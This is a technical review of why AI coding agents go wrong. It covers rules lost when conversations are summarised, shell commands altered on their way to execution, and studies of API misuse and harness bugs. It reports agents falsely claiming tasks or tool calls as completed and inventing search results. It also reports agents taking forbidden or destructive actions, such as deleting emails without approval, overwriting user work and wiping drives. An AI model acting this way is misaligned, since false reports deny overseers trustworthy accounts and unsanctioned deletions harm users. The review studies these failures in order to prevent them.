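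A lost rule is harder to recover because it may exist nowhere outside the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules. They could not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the existing program. On average, the first summary of the conversation omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the request for a summary asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

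Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Summaries written to help the agent continue seem to preserve the goal better than its limits. But cheating in the program-building runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

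### When a lost rule leads to a forbidden action

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) linked lost instructions to actions more directly. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

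The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. Across all 100 sessions, 25 summaries kept it. Deletions therefore occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8 percent) and 28 of the 75 whose summaries lost it (37 percent). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent still disobeyed in some of them, so preserving a rule does not always prevent violations.

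Chen's experiments support the same causal link with other models and rules. Compaction raised violations from 0 to 30 percent across the seven models. In a separate test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 percent of the time after a summary that omitted it, and never after the same summary with the rule restored. Since the summaries differed only in whether they included the rule, the length of the conversation can't account for the difference.

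Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents break rules. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the violation rate fell from 28 to 7 percent. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing secret keys, by only 6. Models often refuse requests to violate those norms even without a rule in the prompt.

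The model that writes the summary can affect rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7 percent of attempts when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93 percent of attempts with its own summaries and in 13 percent with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, but the differences are large. A harness that uses another model to write summaries to save money may therefore change the agent's behaviour.

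The mismatch occurs when the summarising model leaves out a rule because the next step doesn't need it, and the acting model interprets the omission to mean that no such rule applies.

Putting the rule in the system message avoids this loss if the harness does not summarize that message. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but increased them by 50 points when the same rule was in a user message. However, users often state restrictions partway through a task, and these arrive as user messages unless the harness copies them elsewhere. Models also don't always follow a rule that remains in the system message. When an operator's instruction conflicted with a later one, the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested failed to follow the operator's in most cases.

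## What happens to a call between the parser and the program

A harness can parse a call correctly, at the right time, and still run a different action from the one the model called for. This mainly affects shell commands, because several programs with different rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks read the command's text again before anything runs.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* divides the execution path into five steps, and any of them can change a call:

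| Step | What happens | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialisation | The harness packs the arguments into the form the tool takes | Text inserted into JSON without escaping ends at its first quotation mark |
| 2. Host wrapper | The harness puts the command inside a longer one and starts the shell | Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows turns double backslashes into single ones |
| 3. Shell parse | Bash, PowerShell or cmd.exe interprets the command | cmd.exe ends the command at the first line break |
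| 4. Process interface | The shell and operating system hand the arguments to the program | PowerShell 5.1 loses quotation marks inside an argument |
| 5. Target parser | The program interprets its arguments | The program treats a file name that starts with a dash as an option |

### Backticks in a commit message

Gemini-CLI issue 3037, one of the bugs that Chen and colleagues collected, involved a commit message, the note that the version-control program git stores with a set of changes. The model's message contained backticks, and the harness passed it to git through a shell. Suppose the resulting command was this:

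```text
git commit -m "Fix `parse_date` for leap years"
```

Programmers often put backticks around code in ordinary writing, and the model probably used them that way. In Bash, a pair of backticks means "run this command and insert its output", even inside double quotation marks. Bash therefore tries to run a program called parse_date, prints an error because none exists, and inserts nothing. Git receives "Fix", two spaces and "for leap years", and saves the commit. The text between the backticks also disappeared in the reported case.

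The result is worse when the backticks enclose a working command:

```text
git commit -m "Stop running `rm -rf data` on exit"
```

Here Bash would delete the data folder and then save a commit message with a gap in it.

Single quotation marks around the message would prevent both problems, because Bash doesn't interpret the text between them. But they would fail on a message with an apostrophe, which Bash treats as the closing mark.

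### Quotation marks lost on Windows

The next command is correct for the shell that receives it, Windows PowerShell 5.1, and still goes wrong:

```text
python -c 'print("hi")'
```

1. PowerShell removes the single quotation marks. The last argument is now the 11 characters `print("hi")`, as the model intended.
2. To start Python, PowerShell joins the arguments into one string with spaces between them, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* describes. The string is `python -c print("hi")`.
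3. Python's startup code splits the string into arguments again. Under its rules, a double quotation mark only shows where a stretch of text begins or ends, so it removes both. Nine characters are left: `print(hi)`.
4. Python looks for a variable called hi and reports that it does not exist.

The model then receives an error about code it didn't write. With `print("hello world")`, the startup code would also split the argument at the space, and Python would get `print(hello` as the whole program.

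PowerShell 7.3 keeps quotation marks inside arguments, but Microsoft warns that this can break scripts written to work around the old behaviour. On Windows, version 7.3 still uses the old rules for batch files and a few other kinds of program. A model therefore needs the shell's version and the type of program to predict how PowerShell will handle its quotation marks.

### Intent-execution correspondence

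Let *a* be the action that the emitted call denotes under the tool contract, meaning the shell or argument rules that the tool description gives the model. For a command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working directory, the relevant environment settings and the input. Let Π be the execution path, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the action that the receiver at step *i* parses. The path has intent-execution correspondence for the call if *r*<sub>i</sub> = *a* at every step. If it does not, the first divergence is the earliest step at which the action differs:

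FD(*a*, Π) = min { *i* : *r*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *a* }

In the Python example, the action stays intact through the shell parse and changes at the process interface, so the first divergence is 4. In the earlier notation for mismatches, *a* corresponds to *S(m)* and the action that finally runs to *R(m)*.

The method compares actions, so two different texts can count as a match. In Bash, for example, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. The researchers tested the method on 115 pairs of sent and received text labelled by human annotators. Parsing both texts by the receiver's rules classified every pair correctly, whereas comparing the characters wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 pairs in which the action was unchanged.

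"Intent" here means only what the call expresses. If the model writes text that is wrong for its shell, the shell runs it as written, and the fault counts as a generation error. How to classify issue 3037 therefore depends on what input the tool took. If it took a commit message, the harness changed that message by passing it through a shell. If it took a Bash command and the model wrote the double quotation marks itself, Bash ran the command as written, and the fault is a generation error. Chen and colleagues treat the message as a valid string that the harness mishandled, which fits the first case.

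The study distinguishes four ways in which a step changes a call:

- Quote consumption removes quotation marks because a second program parses them, as in the Python example.
- Re-expansion turns plain text into an instruction. A batch file, for instance, replaces `%PATH%` with the value of a system setting.
- Truncation cuts the text short. The software behind Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters as Windows counts them, even though the model finished its call, unlike at a token limit. It also merges pairs of backslashes.
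- An arity change drops an argument or splits it in two.

### How often calls changed in real use

The study's main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows over 11 weeks. Rerunning the commands would have been dangerous, so the researchers used probes they call witnesses. A witness starts the shell the same way the harness does, but replaces the program that would execute the command with one that reports the text it received.

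These steps would not alter most commands, so the published rates cover only exposed calls. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a heredoc (a block of literal text inside a command) or a pair of backslashes, or if it is at least 1,000 characters long. A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts a separate program with a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

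| What the researchers counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Bash calls that changed, Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed PowerShell calls that changed, Claude Code | 125 of 2,407 | 5.2% |
| Exposed PowerShell calls that changed, Codex | 172 of 2,084 | 8.3% |
| Calls with merged backslashes that ran the wrong action without a reported error | 535 of 663 | 80.7% |
| Bash and Python parse errors that the path caused | 306 of 426 | 71.8% |

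Exposed calls made up a quarter of all shell calls, so the changed calls were about 2.5 percent of the total. This is a lower bound because the replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates, and longer wrappers cut off more commands.

But the company's rate may not be typical. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 exposed calls (about 1 percent) changed. The kinds of change were the same, but their frequency evidently depends heavily on what people ask their agents to do.

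Most of the silent changes came from merged backslashes. Suppose a model writes `printf 'C:\\new'` to print the path `C:\new`. If the wrapper removes one backslash, printf reads the remaining `\n` as a line break. It prints "C:" on one line and "ew" on the next, and reports success. The 80.7 percent covers only the calls that ran before the researchers' repair. In the same period the wrapper cut off 11 commands, all of which failed with an error.

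Errors are easier to notice, but they can mislead the model about the cause. Of the 306 parse errors caused by the path, 253 came from cut commands, 46 from merged backslashes and 7 from a quotation mark left open. In each case the agent received an error message about its own text, although that text was valid. It retried successfully in 162 cases, gave up after retrying in 30, and did not retry in 114.

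Anyone who reads only the agent's log is likely to make the same mistake of blaming the model for faults in the path. In a sample of 102 failures, a reference set based mainly on human labels attributed 56 to the path, while a language model judging from the log attributed 97 to the agent's model. This matters to the dispute over who should repair such faults, because the log records the call and its result but not what each step received.

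### Linux and the choice of shell

Linux passes a program its arguments as a list, so no program has to join them into one string and split them again. The held-out Codex calls mentioned earlier, which reached the shell as an argument, all arrived as written. The same was true of 1,779 calls from four harnesses and 4,012 calls from nine developers.

Linux does not protect a harness that handles the command some other way first. Terminus-2, a harness used with the Terminal-Bench benchmark, types commands into an interactive Bash window as a person would. A tab typed there triggers automatic completion, and an exclamation mark between double quotation marks can make Bash search for an earlier command. In public runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 245 batches of keystrokes contained one of these hazards, and 186 of them changed when the researchers typed them through a witness.

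Aider, a coding agent, asks the model for Bash commands but sends them to the system's default shell. On some Linux systems that is dash, which lacks several of Bash's features. This is a contract mismatch in the strict sense. When the researchers ran Terminal-Bench's 89 reference solutions in dash, five stopped at a setting that Bash accepts but dash rejects.

All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call, but six did so only on Windows. The researchers attribute the changes to the specific way a harness launches a shell or program, not to the operating system itself. A harness can use a safe launch method on one system and an unsafe one on another.

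### Tool servers that alter arguments

Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a harness to separate programs called servers. A server that runs commands launches them itself, so the path from the call to the program can be faulty even when the harness is careful. In the study, 10 of 22 MCP servers changed at least one test argument.

Some of these servers don't use a shell. One that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. Another, for SQLite databases, described a nonexistent table when the table's name needed quotation marks. On Windows, a file server that was asked to write a file called `a:b` stored the text in a hidden part of a file called `a`, because Windows gives the colon that meaning. The servers reported success each time, and none of their tool descriptions mentioned the change.

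A structured argument therefore avoids the shell's quoting rules but is still subject to the rules of whatever receives it. In the file server's case, a normal folder listing would show `a` but not `a:b`, which could also mislead a model that later checks its work.

### Failed runs reported as complete

IEC-Bench measures the effect on whole tasks. It includes 67 pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text and the data built from it. The text triggers a change on some execution paths in one version but not in the other. Four models attempted the tasks over several paths.

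Models with only a shell tool solved the hazardous version in 4 to 11 of the 67 pairs on the worst path, where the harness appends the command to a call that starts PowerShell 5.1, compared with 38 to 46 on a control path that changed nothing. Across the hazardous versions and ten multi-line programs, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1 percent) as completed. Some of those runs failed for reasons other than a changed call, so the figure partly reflects a general tendency to report success too readily.

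A smaller experiment isolates the effect better. Thirteen models each had three attempts at a git commit whose message contained quotation marks, using the same kind of PowerShell launch. Every model wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs produced the intended message, and in 19 the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. A damaged commit message does little harm, but an agent could report a damaged backup as complete in the same way.

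### One extra shell

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file, and asked for one Bash command per task. They told the models that Bash would receive the command verbatim. They ran each command that way, then again with a single added step, which wrapped it in `bash -c "..."` without escaping it.

The second shell lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points for all eight model configurations. GPT-5.6-sol's rate fell from 94.6 to 30.4 percent. The model's text was identical in both runs, so its ability to write commands can't explain the difference. Even on tasks without difficult characters, the rate fell by 29 to 57 points. Between 23 and 47 percent of the failing runs returned an exit code of zero, which usually means success, so a harness can't rely on the exit code to detect the problem.

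Li and colleagues left out the escaping deliberately, and their figures don't measure how often deployed harnesses do the same. The arrangement is realistic, though, because commands sent to another machine through ssh also pass through an extra shell. Replaying the answers through a real ssh connection gave the same loss for seven configurations and differed by one task for the eighth.

Telling models about the extra shell helped the stronger ones. With one sentence added to the prompt and no advice about quoting, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate reached 91.1 percent. Six of the eight configurations recovered 30 to 61 points, and the other two recovered nothing. But the adapted commands suit only the path described in the prompt. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol's adapted commands without the extra shell, the success rate was 55.4 percent. If a developer changes the path without updating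 the prompt, the outdated description will cause mismatches.

### Repairing or refusing the call

Li and colleagues could restore every lost success by escaping the command correctly at the point where it entered the second shell, or by saving it as a temporary script. Escaping works only if it follows the right rules at the right step. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* reports a test with 30 faults injected at known steps, in which putting new quotation marks around every argument fixed 3 of them.

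Their own repair, INTACT, sends the call through a channel that the faulty step does not parse. For Claude Code on Windows, it saves the command in a file and gives the wrapper a short instruction to run that file in the same shell, so the wrapper never handles the backslashes. Where PowerShell 5.1 offers no such channel, INTACT escapes the argument according to the receiving program's rules. The earlier example becomes `print(\"hi\")`, which Python's startup code turns back into `print("hi")`.

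If no available form can carry the call, INTACT fails closed: it refuses the call and reports what it did not run and why. For example, it refuses a multi-line command sent to cmd.exe, because running only the first line would be a different action.

The researchers replayed recorded runs with the model's actions held fixed. In 173 pairs, the hazardous version had failed and a call had changed, and 137 of these (79.2 percent) succeeded after the repair. None of the 187 failed pairs without a changed call succeeded, which is good evidence that INTACT repairs only the path. The same team designed the benchmark and the repair, and drew the hazards from changes it had already observed, so an unfamiliar harness might have faults that INTACT does not cover.

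Some paths need more than one repair. On the appended PowerShell path, repairing both the wrapper and the process interface recovered 69 pairs. Repairing only the wrapper recovered 31, and repairing only the process interface recovered none. The first divergence can hide a later one, so a developer has to measure the path again after each fix.

When the researchers showed two Qwen2.5 models the call both as sent and as received, the models did not improve significantly. This fits Li and colleagues' results, in which the weakest models also gained nothing from a description of the path. INTACT, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model's skill. In the company's sessions, it rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed, with a median delay of 4 milliseconds.

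Moving a command into a file creates a new risk, because a permission rule that receives only the instruction to run the file cannot detect a delete command inside it. The harness therefore has to apply its rules to the original call, as the researchers' add-on for Claude Code does.

### Deleted drives

Both studies count changed calls and failed tasks, and neither measures harm. The evidence for harm comes from users' reports, three of which involve nearly the same command. In shortened form:

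```text
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\project\temp\""
```

The command should delete one folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user describes losing about 200 GB in June 2026 and having to reinstall Windows. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell* describes a Cursor agent that emptied most of the D: drive the following month, making about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed in both threads that this kind of nested quoting can redirect a deletion on Windows.

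The likely mechanism is a difference in how shells treat the backslash. In Bash and many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text, but in PowerShell it does not. If PowerShell reads the command first, the quoted text ends at the second quotation mark and contains only `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows a lone backslash means the root of the current drive, so cmd.exe can receive an instruction to delete everything on that drive. The error output in both reports supports this explanation, because it lists protected files under paths that start at the root.

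A Codex user reports the same pattern in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. The command passed through PowerShell and emptied the project folder instead of the drive. The user guesses that the folder's name was lost before rmdir ran, so rmdir defaulted to the current folder.

In all three cases the changed deletion was valid, and nothing blocked it. In the June report, Cursor had recorded the user's approval for deleting a single file, but one step later it ran the recursive deletion automatically. Recovery was unlikely because solid-state drives usually erase freed space soon after a deletion.

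These incidents are stronger evidence of harm than the 717 GB deletion discussed earlier, because the exact commands survive and Cursor's staff recognised the pattern. They still don't establish that the path from parser to program changed a correct call. As in the earlier case, that depends on which shell the tool description specified, and the reports don't include the descriptions.

Which side made the error affects which protection would have worked. INTACT preserves what a call means in the shell that receives it, so if the contract specified PowerShell, INTACT would have delivered the command to delete the drive without changing its meaning. A check that works out the final path and refuses to delete a drive's root would have prevented the deletion of both drives, whichever side made the error.

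## What studies of API misuse show about causes and responsibility

In the deleted-drive cases, blame depends on which rules applied to the command and who broke them. Software engineers call breaking an interface's rules API misuse, and they have studied it in human-written code for decades. Their categories also apply well to agents, except when the model and the harness operate under different rules.

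### Missing and redundant steps

An API places constraints on the code that uses it. For example, a program may have to call two functions in a fixed order or close a file after using it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) define a misuse as code that violates at least one such constraint. They built their classification of misuses from 100 Java examples: 73 from real projects, 17 from a survey of developers and 10 they wrote themselves to cover constraints known from other research.

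The classification describes each violation by the element involved and whether that element is missing or redundant. "Redundant" includes both unnecessary steps and steps that the API forbids, such as removing an item from a list while looping over it.

The scheme applies to agents in both directions, because the harness uses the model's API and the model uses the tools' APIs. The counts below are for the Java misuses, some of which contain several violations. The agent examples are illustrations.

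| Violation | Java misuses | Harness using the model's API | Model using a tool's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 30 | Returns no result for one of the model's calls | Deletes a folder without the required backup |
| Redundant call | 13 | Adds its own text after a tool result | Sends a payment twice |
| Missing condition | 48 | Runs a call without checking for truncation | Overwrites a file without checking whether it has changed |
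| Redundant condition | 6 | Runs calls only if the stop reason is "tool_calls" | Waits for an approval it already has |
| Missing iteration | 1 | Treats a paused turn as finished | Reads only the first page of a long result |
| Redundant iteration | 1 | Resends an unchanged history after an empty reply | Repeats an edit that can't succeed |
| Missing error handling | 10 | Treats a refusal as an answer | Carries on after a failed command |
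| Redundant error handling | 1 | Repairs a broken shell command instead of rejecting it | Suppresses a command's error message |

About half of the missing conditions were checks for null, Java's value for "nothing". The same error occurred in an agent when the CrewAI harness turned a missing coworker into None.

Gemini-CLI issue 13292, which Chen and colleagues collected, is an example of a missing element on the harness's side. When a turn contains tool results, Gemini's API requires the number of results to match the number of calls the model made. In this session the numbers differed, and the API rejected the request. Every later prompt failed with the same error, so the user could not continue the conversation.

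The scheme has no category for a step that is present but wrong, such as a correct call with the wrong path. It also depends on everyone accepting the same constraint. In the notes.txt edit, the model did not check that "Tuesday" occurred only once, which is an omission under the tool's convention but not under the model's own. Someone must therefore decide which convention governs before the scheme can describe a contract mismatch.

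Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that people follow it. Java's documentation thoroughly explains that programmers shouldn't change a list while looping over it. Amann and colleagues reviewed the top 5 percent of 2,854 threads about the resulting error on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 57 percent of those asked how to fix this misuse. The threads leave out everyone who read the documentation and avoided the error, but they weaken the defence that a rule was in the documentation, or in the prompt.

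Automatic detectors often treat the most frequent way of using an API as correct and report deviations as misuses. The four detectors that Amann and colleagues tested had extremely low precision and recall, meaning that most of their warnings were false and they missed most real misuses. A major reason was that unusual code is often correct. A harness developer who infers a model's convention from its typical output faces the same problem. Common practice can also be wrong, as with the Hermes parser that vLLM's documentation recommended for Qwen2.5-Coder.

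### Applications from 2024

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how programs misuse a model's API, and it predates most of today's agents. It examined 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024. Each application retrieved relevant text from a database and added it to a language model's prompt. Most used OpenAI's GPT models.

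The researchers filtered the applications' issue reports to about 3,000 that concerned defects, and confirmed 320 of them. They grouped these into patterns and then searched every application by hand for more instances of each pattern. They identified 546 defects in 18 patterns, and 77 of the 100 applications had more than three types of defect.

Several patterns concern the interface contract directly. Of the 100 applications, 83 did not validate the format of the model's input, 85 allowed input longer than the model's context limit, and 26 had model output in a format that the rest of the program could not use. Because the researchers searched every application, these figures measure how common each defect was in the group, which counts of bug reports can't do. But they count defects in the code rather than failures in use, and the researchers picked the applications by hand.

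Shao and colleagues define an integration failure as one in which each component meets its own specification but the combination fails. This is close to a contract mismatch. In practice, they also required that changing how the components interact could alleviate the failure without retraining the model or patching someone else's library.

The second condition affects who appears responsible, because a study that includes only failures the application's developer could reduce will always find that the developer could have done more. For example, ChatIQ, a chatbot for the messaging program Slack, retrieved the right email about a meeting and then invented two further agenda items. Shao and colleagues classify this as a defect in the prompt because an instruction to answer precisely from the file would make such inventions less frequent, though many people would blame the model. They found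 unclear context of this kind in 77 applications.

### Code that models write

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, studied how language models misuse APIs. They took 3,000 API uses in Python and 3,000 in Java from public code, and removed either the name of the function or its arguments. StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot then filled the gaps, producing 36,000 completions.

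The models reproduced the original function name in 64 to 85 percent of the Python cases and 44 to 61 percent of the Java cases. Two of the researchers then inspected completions that differed from the original and sorted them into four types of misuse. The ranges below cover the three models and both languages.

| Type | Example | Function names | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Calls `setCubic`, which does not exist | 27–41% | 23–43% |
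| Wrong intent | Takes absolute values where the task needs a vector's length | 21–30% | 4–7% |
| Missing item | Leaves out a required argument | 3–13% | 13–29% |
| Redundancy | Initialises a library that has already initialised itself | 5–12% | 6–15% |
| Acceptable after all | Reaches the same goal with different code | 17–33% | 20–43% |

These percentages are shares of the completions that differed from the original, not of all completions. The paper reports 6,701 annotated misuses in one place and a sample of 1,200 failures in another, so the percentages are best read as rough proportions. The last row shows that a considerable share of the deviations from human code were not misuses, which supports what Amann and colleagues found about detectors.

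Two of the types cover errors that the Java classification does not. One is a call to a hallucinated function, which is neither missing nor redundant in the ordinary sense. The other is a call with the wrong intent, which is valid code that does something other than what the task requires. For an agent with access to real files, a call with the wrong intent is usually more dangerous, because a call to a nonexistent tool normally fails.

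The results don't transfer directly to agents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to recall each API from training or infer it from the surrounding code. An agent's model has the tool's schema in its prompt, which should make invented names rarer. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 62 bugs involved an unexpected argument value and only 11 involved an unknown tool or argument name. This supports the expectation only weakly, because the two studies selected their cases very differently.

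"Hallucination" can also be a misleading label. The calls to container.exec in Mavrin's experiment would count as hallucinations, although gpt-oss-20b very probably learned the name from a real tool. The mismatch can be described either as the model making up a tool name or as the harness failing to provide a familiar tool.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested a repair method called Dr.Fix, which prompts a model in stages to detect, classify, explain and correct a misuse. On Java function names, GPT-4o restored the original code exactly in 52 cases with a simple repair prompt and in 96 with Dr.Fix. It still restored 92 when the staged prompts left out the list of misuse types and its examples, so nearly all of the improvement came from working in stages.

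### Bugs that need both a model and a harness

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) call the model-dependent bugs in their collection agent-reactive. Their search covered every issue in the public trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI until April 2026:

| Selection step | Issues left |
|---|---|
| All issues | 32,373 |
| Reports of bugs | 18,161 |
| Bugs whose reproduction involves a call to the model | 11,288 |
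| Reports with enough discussion or a linked code change | 3,037 |
| Bugs that depend on a specific model response | 255 |

The researchers used keyword rules for the early steps, and two of them did the last step by hand. The 255 bugs make up 8.4 percent of the reports they read.

The most common symptom was a silent error, in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result (108 bugs). Next came crashes (71), error messages in place of an answer (34), loops in which the agent kept retrying (33) and hangs (9). The researchers also recorded what the model had done to trigger each bug, and how the project's developers responded:

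| Trigger | Bugs | Most common symptom | Harness fix merged | Developers pointed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| Unexpected argument for a valid tool | 62 | Crash and retry loop (19 each) | 22 | 5 |
| Output conflicts with the message format | 49 | Crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
| Valid action that the harness can't handle | 23 | Crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
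| Model makes up an action or a fact | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Empty response | 12 | Error message (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | 11 | Crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown name for a tool or argument | 11 | Crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

Agent-reactive bugs include more than contract mismatches. Ignored instructions and made-up facts triggered 72 of the 108 silent errors, and a model that makes either mistake usually isn't following a conflicting convention, so the total can't be used as a count of silent mismatches. Format conflicts are the category closest to contract mismatches.

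Some triggers involve no fault by the model. In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary shell command that started a second process and then exceeded its time limit. The harness stopped the command, but the second process kept the output channel open. Codex waited for that channel to close, so the agent stayed in its "working" state indefinitely.

Codex issue 6562 is the opposite case. The agent reported that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to the necessary tools, and the harness, which keeps a list of the calls it runs, had no record of the ones the agent described. A user who read only the report would have believed that the agent had tested the software, but the harness had the evidence to contradict it.

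In CrewAI issue 3154, an agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results without running a search. The model may have made them up, but the cause could also be a mismatch between the model and the harness over when the model should stop generating. If a harness represents tool results as ordinary text and doesn't stop the model after its call, the model may go on to write the result itself. The published description doesn't show which happened.

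### Why one harness crashes and another loops

Suppose a model calls read_file without a path. In a harness with LangChain's usual design, the tool raises an uncaught exception and the session ends. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model as a tool result, and the model tries again. CrewAI often displays the raw error to the user.

The bug counts match these designs. Unexpected arguments led to a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain cases, a retry loop in 13 of 29 Gemini-CLI cases and a displayed error in 5 of 7 CrewAI cases. In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, the model asked to replace text that did not occur in the file exactly as written. The tool reported no match, and the model reread the file and tried another edit with the same flaw. It repeated this until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session.

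The collection doesn't show that returning errors to the model is a bad design. Nobody files a bug report when the model reads an error and corrects its call, so the collection contains only failed recoveries. The choice between crashing and returning the error still matters for safety, because a crash stops the agent, while a loop of failed calls leaves it running. Repeating an edit that never succeeds is harmless, but repeating a call to a tool that sends an email before it fails can send the email many times.

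### The dispute over repair

In Codex issue 5807, a user reported that Codex had overwritten the user's changes to a file without asking permission. The user proposed that the harness record the version of each file and compare it with the file on disk before applying a patch. If the two differed, the file had changed since the model last read it, and the harness could refuse the patch.

An OpenAI developer replied that the team had already tried this, and added, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." The user suggested further workarounds in the harness but had received no answer when Chen and colleagues finished their paper.

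In 114 of the 255 reports, users submitted a code change to the harness, and in another 49 they complained about the harness. Only 7 blamed the model alone, and 5 blamed both. The developers merged a harness fix in 62 cases, said the model should be fixed in 39, joined the discussion without committing to either in 116, and did not respond in 38. Users and developers openly disagreed, with users wanting a harness fix and developers pointing to the model, in just 19 cases (7 percent). Users who want a repair are much more likely to get no clear answer than a refusal.

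These figures probably overstate the preference for harness fixes. Users can send a code change to an open-source harness, but they can't retrain GPT or Gemini. A linked code change also helped a report qualify for the study, and all 83 LangChain and CrewAI reports needed one to be included.

One argument for repairing the harness is that it is the last ordinary code to run before a tool does, so a check there can block a bad call regardless of why the model made it. A developer can test the check and release it within days, and it keeps working when the model changes. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reports that Codex replaced their project with an outdated copy, and argues that this should be impossible without explicit approval of that exact action. The account is unverified, but the demand is reasonable, and only a program that controls the action can guarantee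 that it is met.

Better training, by contrast, only makes errors less likely. If a model independently breaks a rule in one call out of 1,000, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 calls is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. A harness check that catches 99 percent of violations reduces the chance that any get through to about 1 percent. Meyer's objection to having both sides check the same condition is much weaker here, because he assumed that a programmer could read the precondition and make the calling code satisfy it every time, and nobody can do that with a model.

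**The case for repairing the model.** A harness can check only what it can recognise. When a model ignores an instruction, its output is usually well formed, so detecting the error would require interpreting what the user wanted. Even the version check in issue 5807 has gaps. The developer didn't explain in the published reply why the attempt failed, but a model with a shell can write to a file without using the patch tool, a formatter that tidies the file after each edit would trigger false alarms, and a model that receives a refusal can reread the file and then overwrite the user's changes anyway.

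Harness repairs can also tie the code to one model's output quirks. In LangChain, developers now remove a stray "SQLQuery:" label that a model put in front of its database queries, and they loosened a yes-or-no parser to accept "Not relevant (NO)". Each change solved a real problem with one model, but tolerant parsing may misread the next model's output. A better-trained model, by contrast, would help in every harness. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user reports that changing from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 restored normal behaviour on the same project with the same workflow. This is one person's impression, and the user concedes that a routing problem might have been the cause.

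The developers' decisions suggest a sensible division of responsibility between the harness and the model. For unexpected arguments, format conflicts and unknown names, they merged 45 harness fixes and attributed the problem to the model 10 times. For ignored instructions and made-up statements, they merged 12 harness fixes and attributed the problem to the model 27 times. The harness can detect the first kind of error from the call and a list of its tools, but it often can't detect the second kind without knowing what the user intended.

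This division doesn't excuse every refusal. In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return when it had finished, but its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer answered that there was little to do except train the model better. Yet the harness can detect and display that a turn has ended, even if it can't determine whether the work is complete. The "phase" label that OpenAI's newer models attach to messages goes further, and it requires both training the model to write the label correctly and coding the harness to preserve it.

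### When the model is at fault and the harness still needs a repair

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model tried to point the HOME setting, which holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory itself (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions.

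On this account, the model wrote the wrong command and the harness ran it as written, so there was no contract mismatch. Even so, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI first planned to change the developer message, guide users towards safer permission settings and add further safeguards, a response that did not depend on retraining. The best way to prevent another failure can be to change a component other than the one that caused it.

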